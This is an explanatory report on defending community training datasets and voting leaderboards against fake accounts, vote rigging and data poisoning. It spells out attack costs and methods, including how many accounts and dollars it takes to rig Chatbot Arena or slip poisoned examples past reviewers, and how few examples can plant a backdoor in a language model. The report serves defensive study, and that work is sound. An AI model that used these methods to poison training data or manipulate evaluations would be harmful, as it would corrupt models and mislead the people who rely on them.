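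## Can a project stop one attacker from counting as many contributors?

A project can make extra accounts harder to create and limit what each one can do, but it can't exclude them completely unless it trusts someone to check contributors' identities. Sockpuppet detection mostly finds extra accounts after they have done something suspicious. Other defences apply earlier, when an account joins, contributes or votes. These defences address what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence in a system by presenting many false identities.

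### Why false identities are so hard to exclude

The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which is about networks of computers that store copies of each other's files. Keeping a file on three computers protects it only if they really are three computers. A dataset project has the same problem when it asks three accounts to review a reply.

Douceur considered participants who know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority, a participant can test each new identity directly or rely on already accepted identities to vouch for it, but both methods have serious weaknesses.

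A direct test must be a task that one participant can't do twice at once, such as a puzzle that uses most of a computer's power. But a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest one can pass as ten. Everybody must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, one participant can pass it under any number of identities, one after another. The picture puzzles that many websites set for new users have this flaw, because a person can solve one today and another tomorrow.

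Vouching fails once an attacker controls enough member accounts. If a newcomer needs recommendations from three existing members, an attacker with three accounts can recommend any number of others.

Douceur concluded that a system without an authority could keep out false identities only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all participants tested all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

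The authority can be a private company rather than a government or formal agency. Aya let people sign in through Discord or Google, so it relied on those companies to make extra accounts inconvenient. Douceur warns that this kind of reliance is fragile. If Google made it easier to open a second account, Aya would become easier to attack even if it changed nothing itself.

### Following trust through a network of friends

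Some defences use friendships in place of an authority. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but a link to a real user, called an attack edge, needs that user's agreement. If there are few attack edges, the false accounts form a group with few connections to everyone else.

These defences use random walks to look for the bridge between real and fake users. A random walk starts at one user, moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. A short walk from a real user will probably stay among real users, because few links lead to fake ones.

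In *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), a user and a newcomer each start a walk through the network of friends, and the user accepts the newcomer if the walks meet. Walks from two well-connected real users probably will meet, but a false account's walk must first cross an attack edge, a link between a false account and a real user. Each user also fixes in advance where to send a walk that arrives from a particular friend. Walks that arrive over the same attack edge therefore follow the same path, which limits how many false accounts each attack edge can bring in. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long walks with many short ones and lowered the limit, which now grows far more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of users.

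SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, doesn't accept or reject anyone. It produces a list of accounts for people to inspect, in four steps:

1. Staff check some accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among the real ones.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Trust can reach the false accounts only through attack edges.
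3. The process stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of users.
4. The program divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and staff start inspecting from the bottom of the resulting list.

The spread of trust between accounts must stop early. In a small example with five real users and four false accounts, Cao and colleagues gave 648 units of trust to two of the real users. After four rounds, every real user had more trust per friend than any false account. After more than fifty rounds, the trust had spread so evenly that the two groups looked the same.

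They also proved that if attack edges are placed at random in a well-connected network, the number of false accounts that rank above real users grows no faster than the number of attack edges times the logarithm of the number of users. For OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers, the natural logarithm is about 9.5. The theorem leaves out a constant, but if it were 1, each attack edge could get nine or ten false accounts past the check, and three attack edges could get 28 past. A poisoner who needs only twenty accounts might therefore succeed, even though the limit would frustrate a spammer who needs 100,000.

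### Opposite results at Tuenti and Renren

Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people to inspect accounts that users had reported, and only about 5 percent of those accounts were fake. Random samples suggested that about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. Higher up the list, the share fell to about half and then to a tenth.

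The researchers estimated that checking those 200,000 accounts would take staff 570 hours, while finding as many fakes through user reports would take 10,300. However, the 90 percent measures only precision. The recall is unknown because Tuenti kept the number of missed fakes confidential. The researchers also postponed judging very new users, who have few friends even when they are genuine, but on a dataset project new accounts may be the ones that most need checking.

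False accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, behaved differently. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 that the company had identified and found that more than 70 percent had no link to another false account. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million links to real users, about 155 per account. The accounts had sent requests to popular users, who tended to accept strangers. In every connected group, links to real users outnumbered internal links, so there was no narrow bridge between false and real accounts to look for.

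Cao and colleagues note that people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so each false account had at least one link, to whoever had invited it. Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013) conclude more generally in *SybilBelief* that these methods need a network whose links represent trust. They suggest that operators could estimate trust from how people interact or ask users to rate their contacts. Another system, Íntegro, predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and uses those predictions to find false accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision in a later trial at Tuenti.

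It isn't clear that any dataset project has a suitable network. The papers on OpenAssistant and Aya describe contributions and ratings, but not friendships. Ratings are a poor substitute, because a thumbs up for a stranger's answer is weak evidence that the stranger is genuine. The nearest thing to such a network is probably the personal contact between Aya's Language Ambassadors and the people who came to their sessions.

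A project could create a network of contributors by requiring invitations and recording who invited whom. But many of OpenAssistant's volunteers came from YouTube videos, and an invitation rule would have turned most of them away.

Small languages would be another difficulty. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of a network, away from its well-connected centre, can defeat methods of this kind. A language with a dozen volunteers could easily be at the edge. Its honest speakers might also have so few links to the rest of the network that they ranked alongside the fake accounts. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem at Tuenti by choosing trusted accounts in every large community. Aya would have needed trusted accounts in each of its 65 languages.

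### One credential per person

Proof of personhood deals with Douceur's problem by checking people's physical presence instead of testing their computers. In a "pseudonym party", people gather in person, and each receives one token that doesn't reveal their name. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which satisfies Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests. This method would suit Aya's group sessions better than a website with volunteers in dozens of countries.

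*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that works online. It involves a user, an issuer and the service the user wants to join. The issuer first checks that the user is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might check official documents or scan the user's iris, a method described in *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study. The issuer then gives the user a digital credential to keep.

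When a user joins a service, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. A dataset project could receive a code that was always the same for one person on that project but different on every other service. The project could tell that two replies came from the same person without learning who that person was. Anyone who tried to open a second account would produce the same code again.

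The proof protects volunteers' privacy from the project, but they still have to trust the issuer with their documents or an iris scan. If the scan leaks, they can't change their irises as they could a password. People without documents, or who live far from a scanner, may be unable to join, and they may be the speakers a multilingual project needs most. A strict limit of one account also rules out legitimate second accounts, such as those Wikipedia allows for editors who fear persecution.

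Credentials also can't show who is using an account, because someone who has passed the check can sell the account or rent it out. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a shop offering TikTok accounts that had apparently already passed China's real-name check. With personhood credentials, a poisoner who wanted twenty accounts would need twenty people willing to lend theirs. That would hinder someone working alone, but not a group that already has twenty members.

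### What a false account costs

Many websites now use a much weaker check, a code texted to a phone number. Vendors in an underground market run thousands of SIM cards, receive the codes and sell them to people who want false accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices for these codes in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

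The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of verifying one account in the year to July 2025. It was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Discord, one of Aya's two sign-in services, was among the platforms with the largest stocks for sale.

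These prices cover only the phone check, not a finished account, and the service doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Platforms can often recognise virtual phone numbers, but a number from an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms, so each platform's check adds little to the seller's costs. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines more generally what an additional identity costs an attacker when identities can share resources. A dataset project that requires a phone number might assume that each false account costs the attacker as much as a new SIM card, when the actual price is only a fraction of that.

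### Buying votes on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed estimates of what false votes can achieve come from studies of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors to this website enter a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking that matters commercially to AI companies. It has also published more than 100,000 votes as an open dataset, so rigged votes could reach developers who train on preference data. The studies below tested only the effect on rankings, and they used copies of past votes rather than the live site.

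To manipulate a voting-based leaderboard, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program that could recognise most models more than 95 percent of the time. In simulated attacks on a ranking based on about 1.7 million votes, raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Raising the 129th-placed model by four places took 381, because it had received fewer honest votes.

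The attacker also had to request far more comparisons than these figures suggest, because the site chose the models at random. Getting 3,127 useful votes for the fifth-placed model took about 206,000 comparisons. Huang and colleagues express the total cost as:

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price per account + N × cost per action + cost of the recognition program

Here N is the number of actions, including comparisons that end without a vote, and m is the number each account can take before the site stops it. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the main cost is the recognition program, which the researchers estimated at $440. With a limit of 100 actions per account, the attack on first place would need 2,060 accounts. Verifying them by phone at the American price would add about $536.

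*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The scoring method links all the models, so a vote between two of them can also help a third. With 20,000 votes, voting on every comparison raised models about ten places, compared with four places for voting only on comparisons that included the chosen model. Sometimes a few hundred votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

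Both groups tested defences, with mixed results:

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that repeat the same vote many times | Removed about 80 percent of the gain from one simple attack | Attackers can vary their votes |
| Flag accounts whose votes differ from ordinary users' | Caught careless attackers | Attackers can copy the public ranking when voting on other models |
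| Publish a slightly altered ranking | Caught attackers who copied it | Gives honest readers a less accurate ranking |
| Discard votes that strongly contradict past results | Reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven | Also discards some honest votes |

Huang and colleagues also proposed rejecting repeated questions. They estimated that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, since each new question would need its own recognition program. That estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' program could identify models from questions it hadn't seen before.

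Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers, who were adding a login requirement and further checks for bots. They recommend these measures to raise the attacker's costs, but accept that a rich attacker could hire many real users and avoid detection. When the paper was published, the developers knew of no attempts to rig the ranking.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of false votes needed to move a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes, so larger rankings are harder to manipulate. Souly and colleagues found that size gives training data almost no such protection against backdoors in written examples, so a dataset project can't rely on its size.

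Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by up to 15 places using only honest votes. They added votes on questions that suited a particular model, such as questions in a language it handled well, and let the better answer win. A check for false votes would not catch this. Reviewers who see the marmalade limericks one at a time have a similar problem, because each limerick can look fine on its own.

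### Limiting each account to five examples

A cap on contributions would force an attacker to use more accounts. If an attack needs k examples and each account may add c, the attacker needs k/c accounts, rounded up. With k = 100 and c = 5, that is 20 accounts. Their phone checks would cost $5.20 at the American price. The attacker would spend about $25 with a vendor whose numbers worked only 21 percent of the time, if they had to pay for the failures. Even at the Japanese price, it would be about $99.

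The cap would cost an honest project far more. If each of Aya's 2,997 registered users had contributed the maximum, the dataset would have contained:

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 100 examples | Cost at $0.26 each | Largest possible dataset, as a share of Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | $5.20 | 7 percent |
| 20 | 5 | $1.30 | 29 percent |
| 50 | 2 | $0.52 | 73 percent |

Actual losses would be greater, because many people contribute less than the maximum. A cap of five would also have removed whole languages, because the 12 languages with five or fewer writers could have had at most 25 contributions each, half the minimum Aya required to publish a language. OpenAssistant, which also depended on a few very active users, could have kept at most 42 percent of its messages.

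A per-account cap makes an attack more work. Twenty accounts need twenty email addresses and believable histories, and their owner has to avoid obvious links between them. But the person who promoted an obscure artist on Wikipedia used 183 such accounts, so some people will do this work. The cap also leaves investigators less text from each account to compare, and it barely hinders twenty friends who each use their own account.

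### When reviewers don't recognise the poison

False accounts can also approve each other's work. Suppose a project sends each example to three randomly chosen reviewers and accepts it if at least two approve. False reviewers make up 10 percent of the total and always approve poison. If honest reviewers always reject it, a poisoned example passes only when at least two of its three reviewers are false:

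3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So 2.8 percent of the poison gets through. Here, identity checks would be very useful, because without false reviewers none of it would pass.

Now suppose that honest reviewers miss 80 percent of the poison. The chance that a randomly chosen reviewer approves a poisoned example is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82. The chance that at least two of three approve is:

3 × 0.82² × 0.18 + 0.82³ ≈ 0.91

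About 91 percent gets through. Removing every false reviewer would reduce this only to about 90 percent. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Poison that honest reviewers miss | Passes with no false reviewers | With 10 percent false | With 20 percent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 2.8 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 57 percent | 65 percent |
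| 80 percent | 90 percent | 91 percent | 93 percent |

The 80 percent miss rate is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how much poison volunteers miss on a community dataset. The calculation also treats reviewers' mistakes as independent, although a convincing example would probably fool most of them. But if all the honest reviewers missed the same 80 percent, about 81 percent of the poison would still pass.

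Adding reviewers helps only if most of them can recognise the problem. With five reviewers and a majority of three, the share of poisoned submissions that passes falls from 2.8 percent to 0.9 percent when honest reviewers catch everything. When honest reviewers miss 80 percent of poisoned submissions, the share rises from 91 to 96 percent, because a larger vote more reliably reflects the mistake most reviewers make.

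Limiting identities can't fix a review process that doesn't recognise poison. If each account can contribute at most five examples and the attacker controls 10 percent of reviewers, getting 100 poisoned examples into the dataset would take about 715 contributing accounts if honest reviewers caught all the poison, but only 22 if they missed 80 percent of it. Verifying every reviewer's identity would raise that 22 only to 23 if honest reviewers still missed 80 percent.

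## Can contributor reputation be trusted?

Reputation works well against careless or impatient people, but a patient attacker can earn it by doing good work. Maintainers of a community dataset could use reputation to decide whose submissions need less checking and whose ratings should count for more. Either use would save reviewers' time, which is scarce in volunteer projects. OpenAssistant and Aya mostly used points for leaderboards. OpenAssistant's Trollboard directed moderators towards accounts with bad records, but neither project's paper describes letting a good record replace review.

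### Why newcomers start with nothing

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to explain why communities often treat newcomers with suspicion. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points.

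When nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps people honest: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. Cheating gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 points in the next round, when the cheater gets −1 instead of 1. Anyone who will probably still be there for the next round can therefore expect to do better by cooperating.

When anyone can easily create a new name, a cheat can return under another one and find people willing to cooperate again. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a community has even a few malicious members, or if honest members sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than treating all newcomers worse until they have built up a record. Anyone who abandons a name then faces that worse treatment again.

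A dataset project might impose dues on newcomers by fully reviewing every submission they make and giving their votes little weight. Most of the newcomers under these restrictions will be honest. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees as an alternative, but these exclude people who can't afford them. They also proposed giving each person one identifier that can't be replaced, much like the personhood credentials described earlier. A project that used such identifiers could trust newcomers until they misbehaved.

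### Reputation from text that survives

Many websites calculate reputation from the ratings people give each other, which friends and sockpuppets can easily inflate. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes a system that instead raises an author's reputation when later editors keep the author's text and lowers it when they undo the author's edits. The system later became known as WikiTrust.

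For new text, each of the next ten versions by other people adds to the author's reputation. With the settings that worked best in tests, the rule is:

gain = 7.85 × share of the text that survives × (words added)^0.6 × ln(1 + R)

R is the reputation of the person who made the later version. It starts at 0.1 and can't exceed 22,026. If someone adds 100 words and the next editor keeps 80 of them, the author gains about 9.5 points when that editor is new and about 995 when the editor has the maximum reputation. An established editor's judgement therefore counts about a hundred times as much as a newcomer's, and the gap would be far larger without the logarithm, ln.

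A second rule scores changes such as deleting or rearranging text by whether they brought the article closer to a later version or moved it further away. The system multiplies the penalty for moving it further away by about 19, so one bad edit can cancel out many good ones.

Adler and de Alfaro tested the system on the edit histories of the Italian and French Wikipedias by comparing each author's reputation before an edit with how well the edit lasted. On French Wikipedia, other people quickly undid 5.7 percent of registered authors' editing, measured by words affected. For authors in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale, the figure was 23.9 percent.

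Low reputation was therefore a useful warning, but about three quarters of the work by low-reputation authors was not quickly undone, and many of these authors were new. Authors with better reputations accounted for two thirds of the editing that others undid, though much of that editing wasn't bad. Seven volunteers rated a sample of Italian edits and judged 66 percent of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, compared with 16 percent of those by other authors.

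Counting an author's edits worked almost as well as measuring reputation. On French Wikipedia, a low edit count predicted short-lived edits with 21.6 percent precision and 28.3 percent recall, compared with 23.9 and 32.2 percent for low reputation. Adler and de Alfaro think this result overstates how well edit counts work, because the editors didn't know that anyone would judge them that way. If Wikipedia announced that it was using edit counts, people could raise theirs with thousands of pointless changes. The person who promoted an obscure artist across Wikipedia had each new account make dozens of minor edits first. If a dataset project counted submissions, anyone could use a language model to raise their count in an afternoon.

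WikiTrust's first version was also open to manipulation. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) describes how someone could damage an article with one account and gain reputation for a second account by using it to repair the damage. Accounts could also raise each other's reputation by building on each other's text. By the rule above, a new account that kept 80 of another's 100 words would give it 9.5 points, and the second account could then give the first about 235 points in return.

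To prevent this, Chatterjee and colleagues capped the reputation an author could gain at the reputations of the people whose versions the system used for comparison. A group of new accounts could then no longer raise its own reputation. But a strict cap would also stop members of a new community from ever gaining reputation, so they lifted it for edits that had lasted for a while without a negative judgement. The changes didn't make reputation any worse at predicting how long an author's later edits would last.

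According to *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration* (Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2010), a few days is long enough to wait to see whether a Wikipedia edit survives, provided somebody checks new edits within that time. The paper adds that this defence requires content with no "dark corner" hidden from ordinary users. Most of a large dataset is a dark corner in this sense. Aya's volunteers could edit existing pairs, so Aya could have measured how much of a pair survived, but only if somebody chose to edit it. At OpenAssistant, a reply survived if it passed review and nobody later removed it.

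### Weighing reviewers by their record

A project can also measure how reliable its reviewers are. The most direct way is to mix in gold tasks, whose right answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to reviewers who do well on them. Gold tasks also expose people who click at random.

Scoring reviewers on gold tasks, which have known answers, is much less useful against a group that compares notes. Suppose a project has 50 gold tasks and shows each reviewer ten of them, chosen at random. If ordinary replies go to only three reviewers, any reply that four members of the group have seen must be a gold task. A group with twenty accounts could expect to identify about 29 of the 50 this way. The project could show each gold task to only three reviewers, but it would then need many more gold tasks.

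False reviewers may not need to recognise gold tasks. They can review everything honestly except the group's own poisoned examples, such as limericks about marmalade. Unless the gold tasks include something similar, they will get a perfect score.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They applied it to doctors who had separately assessed the same patients. The method estimates how often each person gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's answer to each question, and uses it to estimate everyone's error rates. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

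A simplified example gives each reviewer a single accuracy figure. Ana is right 95 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla are right 60 percent of the time. Ana calls a reply bad, while Ben and Carla call it good. If half of all replies are bad, the two possibilities have these weights:

- Bad: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076
- Good: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009

The probability that the reply is bad is 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.009), or about 89 percent, so Ana's vote outweighs the other two. But if only 1 percent of replies are bad, the probability given the same three votes is 8 percent. When poisoned examples are rare, one good reviewer's objection may not be enough to reject one.

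Adler and colleagues built a related system, Crowdsensus, for corrections to business listings on Google Maps. In simulation, estimating each user's truthfulness cut the error rate from 7.9 to 2.8 percent with ten answers to each question, and from 22 to 12.6 percent with five. The simulated users made their mistakes independently, which real users often don't. Adler and colleagues point out that a hundred people who give the same phone number for a restaurant may all have read it on the same coupon.

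Coordinated reviewers can cause this kind of model to rate honest reviewers as unreliable. Suppose five reviewers judge the same 100 replies, 20 of which are poisoned. Two honest reviewers reject all 20, and three false reviewers approve everything. The model starts from the majority vote, which labels all 100 replies good. It then estimates that the false reviewers make no mistakes and that the honest ones wrongly reject a fifth of the good replies, and later rounds build on this error.

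A single dishonest reviewer can also do more damage when votes are weighted by past accuracy than when they count equally. Someone who judges 980 replies correctly and approves 20 poisoned ones is 98 percent accurate, even if the project eventually discovers all 20. Suppose this person approves a reply and two honest reviewers, each 85 percent accurate, reject it. A simplified calculation gives a 60 percent chance that the reply is good. With equal votes, the two honest reviewers would have kept it out.

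### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to add context to misleading posts, deals with coordinated voting differently. Contributors write notes and rate other people's, and the site shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A program learns these disagreements from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. In its basic form, it fits this equation to all the ratings at once:

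predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people liking notes that suit their own side. The program attributes ratings to this term where it can, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only when people on both sides support it.

A simplified example leaves out the overall average and the raters' generosity, and places each rater at either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 give a note 1, and ten at −1 give it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. To match these ratings, the note's helpfulness plus its viewpoint must equal 1, and its helpfulness minus its viewpoint must equal 0, so both are 0.5. A note that all hundred people rated 0.8 would have a lower average but a higher helpfulness score of 0.8. Adding another thousand supporters at +1 wouldn't raise the first note's helpfulness score.

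This makes crude vote-stuffing much less effective, but a group could still place accounts on both sides by giving each a suitable voting history. Blocking a note may be easier. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (*Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025), bad raters making up 5 to 20 percent of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The simulations don't show how often people have done this on X.

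A dataset project might use this method for contested subjects, where one political camp could otherwise vote its own answers to the top. The method would need far more ratings than OpenAssistant's three per message. Because it detects only one-sided support, it would do little against harmless-looking poisoned examples such as the marmalade limericks, which people on both sides of a political divide might enjoy.

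### The trusted maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it for years, almost alone and without pay. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next from public emails and code records.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. More followed, and Collin began accepting them. In the spring of 2022, two other people unknown to the project complained on its mailing list about slow progress, and one pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. In June, he wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

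By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a first release in March 2023. In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly useful work, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On certain Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands over the internet.

The backdoored version reached test and development editions of several Linux systems, but not most of the stable editions that companies rely on. On 29 March, 34 days after the release, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund announced that he had found the backdoor while investigating why logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether one person or several used the name. Many investigators suspect that the accounts that pressured Collin were part of the same operation.

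Jia Tan would have scored well under almost every scheme described here. He or she spent far longer earning trust than most projects would ask of a newcomer. Jia Tan made many changes and most of them lasted, so both an edit count and WikiTrust would have given a high score. WikiTrust's defences against sockpuppets wouldn't have helped, because the work was real. Gold tasks and Dawid and Skene's model would probably have rated Jia Tan a competent reviewer. Routine maintenance doesn't divide people into camps, so a method like that of Community Notes would have given no reason for suspicion. Jia Tan might also have passed a check for being one real person.

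Reputation might have helped with the complaints. The accounts that sent them had almost no record, so a project that gave newcomers' opinions little weight would have had good reason to ignore them. But the senders were trying to wear down one tired man, who would have read their emails whatever their reputation scores.

Freund found the backdoor by noticing a half-second delay in the finished software, not by examining its author's record. A poisoned dataset might not give even that small a sign.

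### Should someone have to vouch for a newcomer?

In 2026, open-source maintainers began discussing a more personal kind of reputation. Language models had made it easy to produce long, plausible changes to software, and maintainers couldn't keep up. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) reports that some people submitted more than ten changes to one of his projects in a day. He used to give newcomers priority, but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software.

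In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto released *Vouch*, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. Members can also block people by denouncing them. The project keeps both lists in a text file and can import other projects' lists, so trust can carry over from one project to another. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

Hashimoto argues that the effort of understanding a program used to keep out most poor contributions, and that AI tools have removed this barrier. Maintainers still know whom they trust, so he thinks they should make that trust explicit by vouching for contributors. Vouching requires no documents or fees, and a maintainer can vouch for someone after a short conversation.

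The objections are partly about fairness. People tend to vouch for people they know, so a community may become more uniform and harder for a stranger to join. *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), from the foundation behind the free game-making program Godot, describes a similar worry about restrictions in general. The project has too few reviewers for the changes it receives, but it wants to keep training newcomers because they are its future reviewers.

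The other objection is that vouching could weaken security. Once one member has vouched for somebody, the rest may become less careful, and an attacker like Jia Tan could exploit that. Collin had in effect vouched for Jia Tan because of his months of good work. If projects share their lists, one mistaken judgement can spread to all of them.

The column *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that these restrictions reduce the volume of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. It notes that the malicious releases in both the XZ case and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, came from accounts people already trusted. Since June, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has let projects cap how many proposed changes an outsider can have open at once. In October, it added automatic exemptions for accounts that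 are old enough or have had enough changes accepted. These exemptions may reduce clutter, but they are a form of edit count, so Jia Tan would soon have qualified for one.

Both sides have a good case because they worry about different dangers. Vouching would stop a flood of machine-written replies from strangers and make it harder to bring in twenty new sockpuppets. It would do little to stop someone willing to spend months making friends. For datasets, vouching would suit languages where Aya's ambassadors already met volunteers in person, but like an invitation rule, it would turn away strangers.

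### Undetected poison earns reputation

Every reputation scheme based on past work treats a contribution as good until somebody finds something wrong with it. If reviewers approve a marmalade limerick, the approval improves the records of its author and any false reviewers who approved it. Attackers therefore gain more reputation when their poison is harder to detect.

Reputation still limits the damage that careless people can do, including the Aya contributor who repeatedly misunderstood the format. It also makes large numbers of false accounts more work to establish. If a project reduces its checks only after 50 accepted contributions, someone with twenty accounts must first supply 1,000 good ones. But someone with a single account needs only 50, so the rule gives an attacker a reason to build up just one account. Raising the requirement to 500 would also keep most honest volunteers from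 qualifying, since Aya's averaged about 68 contributions each.

Good work is also getting easier to produce. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80 percent of proposed changes to his project involve AI, and says these have gone from badly wrong to roughly right over the past year. This helps his project, but it also means that an attacker could build an excellent record with little effort.

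Delaying credit would help if somebody used the delay to look for problems. Software developers have debated similar "cooldowns", in which they wait before installing a new version of a package. LWN, a Linux news site, reports an estimate that cooldowns could cut exposure to attacks by 80 to 90 percent. Critics asked whether they would still work if everybody waited. Woodruff, who advocates them, replied that security companies and the people who run package sites would still be looking. A two-week cooldown would have been too short for XZ Utils, where the backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days. Dataset examples have no such industry checking them, so a project should give credit after a second check, rather than simply after a month.

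A project can also let reputation decay. If reputation halves every six months without activity, an account with 800 points will have 100 after a year and a half. This limits what someone can do by stealing or buying an inactive account. It wouldn't have affected Jia Tan, who stayed active, and it would be hard on occasional volunteers.

The most useful safeguard is to keep checking some of everyone's work, however good their record. If reviewers check a share p of a trusted account's submissions and recognise a share d of the poison they see, their chance of catching at least one of n poisoned examples is:

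1 − (1 − p × d)^n

If an account submits 100 poisoned examples and reviewers recognise only 20 percent of those they check, checking a tenth of the account's work gives an 87 percent chance of catching at least one. Checking 2 percent lowers that chance to 33 percent. These figures assume that every poisoned example is equally hard to recognise. If reviewers can't recognise the kind of poison being used, checking more examples won't help.

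Finding one poisoned example from an account can be enough to expose the rest, if the project then rereads everything that account wrote or approved. The reviewer shouldn't be someone whose own reputation depends on that account's ratings. If a language has only one contributor, as Zulu did at Aya, the project would have to recruit another speaker to check that person's work.

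## Can poisoned examples be found in the data itself?

Programs can find poisoned examples that are badly written or plainly mislabelled, but in most tests they have missed the majority of those that look like ordinary contributions. Their advantages over volunteers are that they can scan the whole dataset and compare each example with thousands of others, whereas OpenAssistant's reviewers saw one conversation at a time.

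A filter's usefulness depends on how many poisoned examples it misses. Fifty to a few hundred can plant a simple backdoor, and sometimes fewer are enough. In *PoisonForge*, with 10 poisoned examples among 1,000, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on 11 of 12 models under the settings most favorable to it. A filter that removed 90 of 100 poisoned examples might therefore still leave too many.

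*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, explains that filtering assumes poisoned examples look unusual, since they must differ from the rest of the training data to have an effect. The marmalade limericks differ from other answers because they rhyme, so a filter will find them only if it measures something that rhyming affects.

### Badly written text

The simplest filters look for bad writing. An existing language model estimates the probability, p, of each token given the text before it, and the filter calculates the text's perplexity:

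perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of one in four, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of one in 1,000. A project can discard every example with a perplexity above a cutoff. It can also use a quality classifier, a program that grades writing.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used poison to teach models a secret reply to a secret prompt, to help dataset owners prove that a company had trained on their data. A quality classifier from NVIDIA graded every poisoned text as low quality, and the researchers report that a perplexity cutoff would also have removed them.

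These texts were easy to catch because they were close to gibberish and the researchers hadn't tried to disguise them. The researchers were also testing pretraining, where nobody reads most of the data. OpenAssistant's reviewers would probably have rejected such texts without a program's help.

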